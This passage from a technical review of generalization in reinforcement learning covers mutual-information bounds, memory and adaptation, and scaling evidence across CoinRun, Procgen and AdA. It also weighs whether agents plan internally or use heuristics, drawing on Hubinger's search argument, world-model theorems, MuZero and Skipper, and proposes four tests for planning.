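Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the number of candidates with the mutual information I between the trained policy and its training levels. This measures how much the policy has retained about those particular levels. If C is the range of possible returns, then

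expected gap ≤ √( 2C²I / n ).

With C = 1 and I = 2, the bound is 0.2 for 100 levels, 0.1 for 400 and 0.02 for 10,000. It shrinks this fast only if I stays constant. If the network retained the same amount about every additional level, I would grow in proportion to n and the bound would not shrink.

The table compares the gaps measured in Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun experiments with the square-root rate. The last column applies that rate, starting from the small network's gap at 100 levels. All gaps are in percentage points.

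| Training levels | Small network | Deeper network | Square-root rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32.7 | 32.8 | 32.7 |
| 1,000 | 23.2 | 12.9 | 10.3 |
| 4,000 | 11.8 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| 16,000 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 2.6 |

Both gaps shrink more slowly than the square-root rate at first and faster later, probably because the networks memorize small sets of levels but retain much less about each level once there are thousands. This is consistent with the bound, which only sets a maximum and allows I to vary.

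An experiment by Bertran and colleagues shows how much an agent gains from memorizing levels. Their CoinRun agent trained on 500 levels averaged 9.74 out of 10 points on those levels and 7.47 on new ones. An agent trained on unlimited levels averaged 9.14 on the same 500 and 9.05 on new ones. On the 500 levels, it also took nearly five more steps than the first agent to reach the coin, as one would expect if it had not memorized the hazards.

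### Why the best policy may have to adapt

A limited training set can also change which policy is best. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, illustrate this with a robot that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map or look through the enclosure windows, a method that works 95% of the time. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favors the map. If it then misreads one new map in five, looking through the windows would have worked better.

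The map shows exactly where the otters are, but the robot is uncertain because its training left open how to read maps it has not seen. More generally, many possible environments are consistent with a limited set of training levels, and at test time the agent acts in one of them without knowing which. Ghosh and colleagues show that the policy with the highest expected return generally needs memory, because early events in an episode are evidence about which environment the agent is in. Without memory, the best policy generally involves some randomness. The agent does not need to adapt if a single policy is optimal in all the possible environments.

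They demonstrated the problem with a game in which the agent guesses the label of an image until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. A conventionally trained agent kept repeating its first wrong guess. Suppose the first guess is right for 80% of new images, the second choice is right for the rest, and an episode allows 20 guesses. An agent that repeats its first guess loses 20 points on every fifth image, or 4 per image on average. One that moves on to its second choice loses 0.2 on average. Both agents behave the same way on the training images, because their first guess there is always right.

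Biedenkapp's two-button game hides a number that the agent needs. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent can learn everything it needs to know if it trains on enough levels, so adaptation should become less useful. But however many tasks AdA trains on, it can't know in advance which hidden rules the next task will have.

A drawback of memory is that an agent can use it to recognize a training level and repeat what worked there, as Bertran and colleagues point out. The AnyMDP network seems to have done this when it trained on only 100 worlds.

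Ghosh and colleagues based a method on their argument and tested it in four Procgen games with 200 training levels. The method trains four policies on overlapping samples of the levels, penalizes them for disagreeing and combines them into one. The combined policy beat PPO on unseen levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish. These results support acting less rigidly under uncertainty, but the policy has no memory, so they do not test adaptation within an episode.

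### What made the curves steeper or flatter

**Network size.** CoinRun's deeper network needed far fewer levels than the small one, and Sokoban's larger network had a much smaller gap with 10,000 levels. AdA's larger network gained more from the larger pool of tasks, which the team took as a sign that large networks overfit small pools. These findings are compatible because the deeper CoinRun network soon had almost no room to improve, while AdA's tasks left plenty.

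**Task selection.** In *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Garcin, Guo and colleagues studied how the choice among 200 Procgen levels affects the gap. They estimated an upper limit on I by measuring how well a simple classifier could identify the current level from the network's internal activity. Higher estimates correlated with larger gaps. Choosing levels where the agent's value estimate was least accurate lowered the gap without adding any levels. An agent can predict its return on a level very accurately only if it recognizes the level, so this rule avoids levels it has begun to memorize. Selecting directly for low I reduced the gap most, but impaired learning enough to cancel the benefit.

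Garcin and colleagues also found that generating extra levels reduces memorization, but that the agent learns behavior unsuited to the levels of interest if the new levels differ too much from them. To address this, they used a generative model that produces levels similar to the original ones.

**Task complexity.** Agents needed at least eight times as many levels in RandomMazes as in CoinRun to bring the gap below two points. Enlarging AdA's network stopped helping sooner when every task took place in an empty room.

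When the number of training steps is fixed, an agent with more levels repeats each one less often. The CoinRun agent with unlimited levels played about two million levels in its 256 million steps. At that pace, an agent with 100 levels plays each one 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels plays each one about 125 times. None of the CoinRun runs held the number of repetitions per level constant.

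Too little training can also hide the value of more levels. In CoinRun-Platforms, agents trained on unlimited levels averaged 15.9 points on unseen levels after two billion steps, barely more than agents trained on 409,600 levels. But Cobbe and colleagues report that training with unlimited levels converged only after about six billion steps, at around 20 points. Taufeeque and colleagues found that Sokoban agents began to benefit from standing still at the start of a level within 70 million steps of training. With further training on the same set of levels, this benefit grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones.

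### Where there is evidence for a power law

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that performance forms a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes, the sign of a power law, when plotted against either network size or memory length. The network-size result comes from seven networks, and the memory-length result comes from four lengths that span a factor of seven. The team calls the network-size result only "indicative" of a power law.

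The paper's abstract also mentions a scaling law for the richness of the training tasks. The evidence for this law is much weaker, because the team compared only two pool sizes, and a straight line fits any two points.

No experiment in the table establishes a power law in the number of levels or environments. Under a power law, the small CoinRun network's gap would be proportional to n^(−α), where n is the number of levels and α is constant. But α is about 0.15 between 100 and 1,000 levels, 0.5 between 1,000 and 4,000, and 1.4 between 4,000 and 16,000. AnyMDP's gain rises steeply and then levels off. A line fitted to RLVE's results at its four collection sizes would partly reflect which environments the team added at each step, not just how many.

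## Internal planning or broad heuristics

Training on more levels usually raises scores on unseen ones, but higher scores are consistent with either internal planning or a broad stock of heuristics. There are theoretical arguments for both, and some experiments have compared agents with and without a built-in planner.

### Why variety might favor search

Hubinger and colleagues argue that sufficiently varied training should push a network toward learned search. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Reaching a given level of performance takes a minimum number of bits. Training can use these bits to tune the network's responses in advance, or to build a network that searches for a good response when given a new task.

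Their toy model assumes an environment with N instances, each requiring a completely different policy. Training supplies P bits in total. Building a search procedure that contributes x bits at decision time costs f(x) of them, and training spreads the rest evenly over the N instances. Each instance then receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. Advance tuning has to cover every instance, so its share shrinks as N grows. Search works only on the instance at hand, so it always contributes the full x. The table shows an invented example with P = 10,000 and f(x) = x².

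| Instances | Best x | Bits per instance with search | Bits per instance without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Search adds almost nothing with 10 instances, but it doubles the total with 200, where the best choice is to use every bit to build search.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training tends to favor simple networks, and that a general procedure for finding a path takes up less space than a list of every turn in a long maze. If the bias toward simplicity is strong enough, training could produce search even with a single maze.

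### Why heuristics might be enough

The toy model depends on every instance needing a completely different policy. Suppose instead that a million mazes contain only 50 kinds of junction, and one good rule for each kind is enough. Training then has to tune only 50 rules. In the example above, each rule would receive 200 bits without search and 212.5 with it, and adding another million mazes would not change either number. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague, since an environment can vary endlessly in its details while its main features stay the same. XLand's goals, for example, all combine the same few conditions.

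Search also requires computation at every decision. With four possible actions, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, ways to choose the next ten. A typical network does a fixed amount of computation per action, so it can examine few of these sequences, and any layers it uses for search are unavailable for other work. Hubinger and colleagues agree that pressure for fast decisions favors heuristics prepared in advance. They add that developers usually use far more computation to train a model than to run it, which tends to produce "a network of highly-tuned heuristics". Search may also be hard to learn, because training proceeds by small improvements and half a search algorithm may not improve performance at all.

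However, a network can plan without listing every sequence. The Sokoban network extends routes square by square and uses its memory to spread the work over several ticks. Hubinger and colleagues had expected memory to favor learned search for this reason.

The number of levels therefore matters less than whether the right action depends on distant consequences. In CoinRun, a rule about the next hazard is usually enough. In Sokoban, whether a push is safe may depend on where another box must go 30 moves later, and local rules would need many exceptions to cover such cases. To test the variety argument directly, researchers could train identical networks on different numbers of levels and look for planning in each. Guez and colleagues varied the number of Sokoban levels but compared success rates, not what the networks computed.

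### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents", which is among the strongest recent statements for internal models. They prove a theorem against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model, so that intelligent behavior needs no internal representation of it. Researchers use "world model" in several senses (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Here it means an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state.

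The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, fixed rules and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, receives a goal as input and does not randomize. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, and its depth is the number of subgoals. A goal can also include alternatives, such as "fix the machine or alert an engineer". For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at most a fraction δ below the best achievable chance.

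The proof recovers P by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens with an unknown probability and then closes again. A researcher offers two alternatives:

- press a red button, then have the door open at most 6 times in 20 pushes;
- press a green button, then have it open more than 6 times in 20 pushes.

The robot has to commit with its first action, so a competent robot presses the button for the more likely outcome. If the true probability is 0.35, there is a 42% chance that the door opens at most 6 times, and the robot presses green. When the researcher raises the limit to 7, the chance becomes 60% and the robot switches to red. The switch at 7 out of 20 gives an estimate of 0.35. The researcher gets this estimate from the robot's choices without looking inside its network.

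Longer sequences allow finer estimates. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is 0.07 at a depth of 101 and 0.007 at 10,001. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best achievable success rate (δ = 0.9) has a maximum error of 0.02 at the greater depth. The bound is less useful for rare events. With P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, it is 0.015, which is more than P itself, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen.

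Short-sighted agents are an exception. If an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach immediately after its first action, its choices place no useful limits on any of the probabilities. An agent therefore needs a world model, in this sense, only if it can achieve goals that take several steps.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

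*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize and to agents that see only part of the state, provided δ is below ½. It also shows that goals with just two alternatives are enough for agents that do not randomize.

### Why a recoverable model may go unused

The theorem describes the information in an agent's choices but doesn't show how the agent makes them. A robot could store a table with the correct button for every either-or goal. A researcher could then work out the door's probability from the robot's choices, even though the robot only looks up answers. Training may have done all the calculation in advance. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves that a model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

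Cifuentes's proof for partly visible environments is an even clearer example. An optimal policy for its goals presses the right button and then moves at random, because random movement will eventually produce all the required attempts. The robot only has to work out which button to press, and it could look that up too. This works only because the goals have no time limit. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if slow success counted for less.

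The Manhattan taxi network that Beckmann and colleagues examined has an accurate map but seems to choose its turns by a heuristic. This 2026 result is among the strongest recent evidence for heuristics.

The theorem also does not directly cover the agents in earlier sections. CoinRun and Sokoban agents pursue one fixed goal, so they cannot be queried with a series of different goals. The XLand agent accepts many goals, but it sees only part of its world and earned no reward on several solvable tasks. For those tasks δ is 1, which makes the bound infinite.

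### MuZero on Procgen

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tests whether agents built to plan do better on unseen levels. It uses MuZero, an agent that learns to predict rewards, values and its own likely actions. Before each move, MuZero uses these predictions to search a tree of possible action sequences. It also trains its policy to match the search results.

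The comparison agent used Q-learning with the same network design but had no model or search. Another version learned a model that predicted five steps ahead but never used it for planning. All the agents trained on 500 hard levels of each Procgen game for 30 million frames. The scores are average normalized returns on unseen levels.

| Agent | Learns a model | Plans with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
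| Q-learning | No | No | 0.36 |
| Q-learning with a model | Yes | No | 0.45 |
| MuZero | Yes | Yes | 0.50 |
| MuZero, also trained to predict its future internal states | Yes | Yes | 0.64 |

Nearly two thirds of MuZero's advantage over Q-learning came from learning the model, which probably improved the network's representation of the game. Planning accounts for the other 0.05, and this figure combines the benefit of search during play with its benefit during training. The additional prediction task then raised the score by 0.14, as much as the model and planning together. Anand and colleagues also say that very shallow planning, perhaps a single step, may be enough in these games. Procgen is thus a poor place to look for the benefits of long plans. (The more recent model-free scores of about 0.7 come from the easy setting, so they are not comparable.)

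Planning helped less reliably with new tasks for a simulated robot arm. After training on 10 tasks, MuZero succeeded in 26.5% of first attempts at unfamiliar ones, compared with 6.8% for Q-learning. After training on 45, the figures were 17.7% and 10.8%, and fine-tuning both agents on the new tasks put Q-learning slightly ahead, at 78.1% to 76.7%. Anand and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle may have been finding out what the new task rewards. An agent has to discover the goal by exploring before it can plan toward it, and in-context adaptation provides this kind of skill.

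### Skipper in the lava mazes

Zhao, Alver and colleagues (2023) varied both the number of training tasks and the type of agent in *Consciousness-Inspired Spatio-Temporal Abstractions for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent must cross a 12×12 grid without stepping into lava. In training, each square has a 40% chance of being lava, and the generator guarantees a safe path. The test grids range from 25% to 55% lava.

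Their planner, Skipper, generates a set of possible checkpoints and estimates how far apart they are for an agent with its current skills. It finds the best route through this small network, heads for the first checkpoint, and can replan along the way. The model-free baseline shares Skipper's basic architecture. The team trained both agents on 1, 5, 25, 50 or 100 fixed tasks, or on a new task in every episode, with 20 runs of each.

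With 50 training tasks, the baseline did well on the grids it had trained on but much worse on new ones, while Skipper generalized significantly better. Both improved as the number of tasks grew, but the baseline roughly matched Skipper only when every episode brought a new task. Varied training can therefore make up for the lack of a built-in planner, though these mazes required a great deal of variety.

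The result does not show whether all that variety led the baseline to learn to search, as Hubinger and colleagues' argument predicts, or finally gave it enough heuristics, as the opposing argument predicts.

Skipper's advantage may not come mainly from planning either. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) describes a version that ignored the checkpoints and always headed straight for the goal. It learned more slowly than the planning version but caught up later. Another component, which focuses the network on the relevant parts of the grid, clearly improved generalization. A built-in planner also doesn't guarantee success. Director, another planning agent, got rapidly worse as the number of training tasks increased. But when Zhao replaced 10% of actions with random ones, the model-free baseline trained on 50 tasks fell below even Director,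 presumably because the random moves pushed it off the routes it had memorized.

### Four tests

Four kinds of test can help distinguish planning from heuristics, though each has a weakness.

One test for internal planning is to give the agent a task that combines familiar steps in a new order, where the right first step depends on later ones. Ideally, that first step looks bad when the agent takes it, such as moving away from the goal. An agent that relies on local rules should do poorly, unless it can easily succeed by trial and error or its training included similar combinations.

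One test for planning gives the agent more time to compute before it acts, but no new information. A planner can use the time to extend or correct its plan. A network that doesn't plan can also benefit if it needs the time to process its observations, so better performance alone isn't enough to show planning. If the agent is planning, the benefit should be greatest in tasks that require longer plans.

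Researchers test for internal planning by using a probe to predict the agent's later actions from its internal activity. The probe has to predict them better than one that sees only the observation. Fixed habits also make actions predictable, so evidence that the network evaluates and rejects alternative actions is a more convincing sign of planning.

To test for planning, researchers edit the future steps that the network represents and check whether the agent's behavior changes to match. They have to edit these steps rather than the current target, because changing the target would also redirect an agent that relies on heuristics.

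The table applies these tests to the main cases. "Not run" means DeepMind reported no such test and outsiders cannot run one. "None known" means the studies described earlier include no such test, though someone may have run one.

| Case | New dependent steps | Extra computation | Future actions decoded | Plan edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun and Procgen | None known | None known | Next move only, in Heist | No, only the target, in Maze |
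| Maze agents trained by regret | Weak: some much larger mazes solved, but wall-following would be enough | None known | None known | None known |
| XLand agent | Mostly failed: one ramp built, never several | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| AdA | Mixed: combined eight objects, failed Spacer Tool | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| XLand-MiniGrid baseline | Poor scores when rules were hidden | None known | None known | None known |
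| Kinetix | Weak: reversed before a jump in about 5% of first attempts | None known | None known | None known |
| Pretrained models | Unclear: pretraining may have covered the steps | None known | None known | None known |
| Sokoban, DRC | Passed on trap levels, given time | Passed, with more time needed for longer corridors | Passed, up to 50 moves ahead | Passed, by switching to another route |

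Only the Sokoban agent has clearly passed all four tests. Bush and colleagues call their results the first non-behavioral evidence that a model-free agent can learn to plan internally. The empty cells for other agents are not evidence against planning. The XLand agent's behavioral results, particularly its trial and error with the three cubes, do favor heuristics. For most other agents, the available results fit either explanation.

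### Adaptation without planning

AdA's improvement over repeated trials is evidence of in-context adaptation, which differs from planning. Adaptation requires new evidence, such as the reward for touching two objects together, while planning requires only time to work out the consequences of what the agent already knows. In Mikulik and colleagues' bandit tasks, for example, an agent can adapt without predicting any sequence of actions. Conversely, a Sokoban agent can plan on its first attempt at a level because it sees the whole board and the rules never change.

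To test whether AdA plans internally or relies on broad heuristics, researchers could let it discover several rules in one trial, then give it a goal that requires using those rules in a new order. An agent that can plan with the rules might succeed at the first attempt, while one that mainly repeats what earned a reward would have to experiment again. The researchers would also need to keep such changes of goal out of training, or AdA could learn a heuristic for them.

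Pretrained models complicate the tests because they can plan partly in text, writing out several plans and reading them back to compare them before acting. Limiting how much a model may write would test whether its success depends on written planning. If it still solved tasks with many dependent steps when it had to act immediately, researchers could use probes and interventions to look for planning inside the network.
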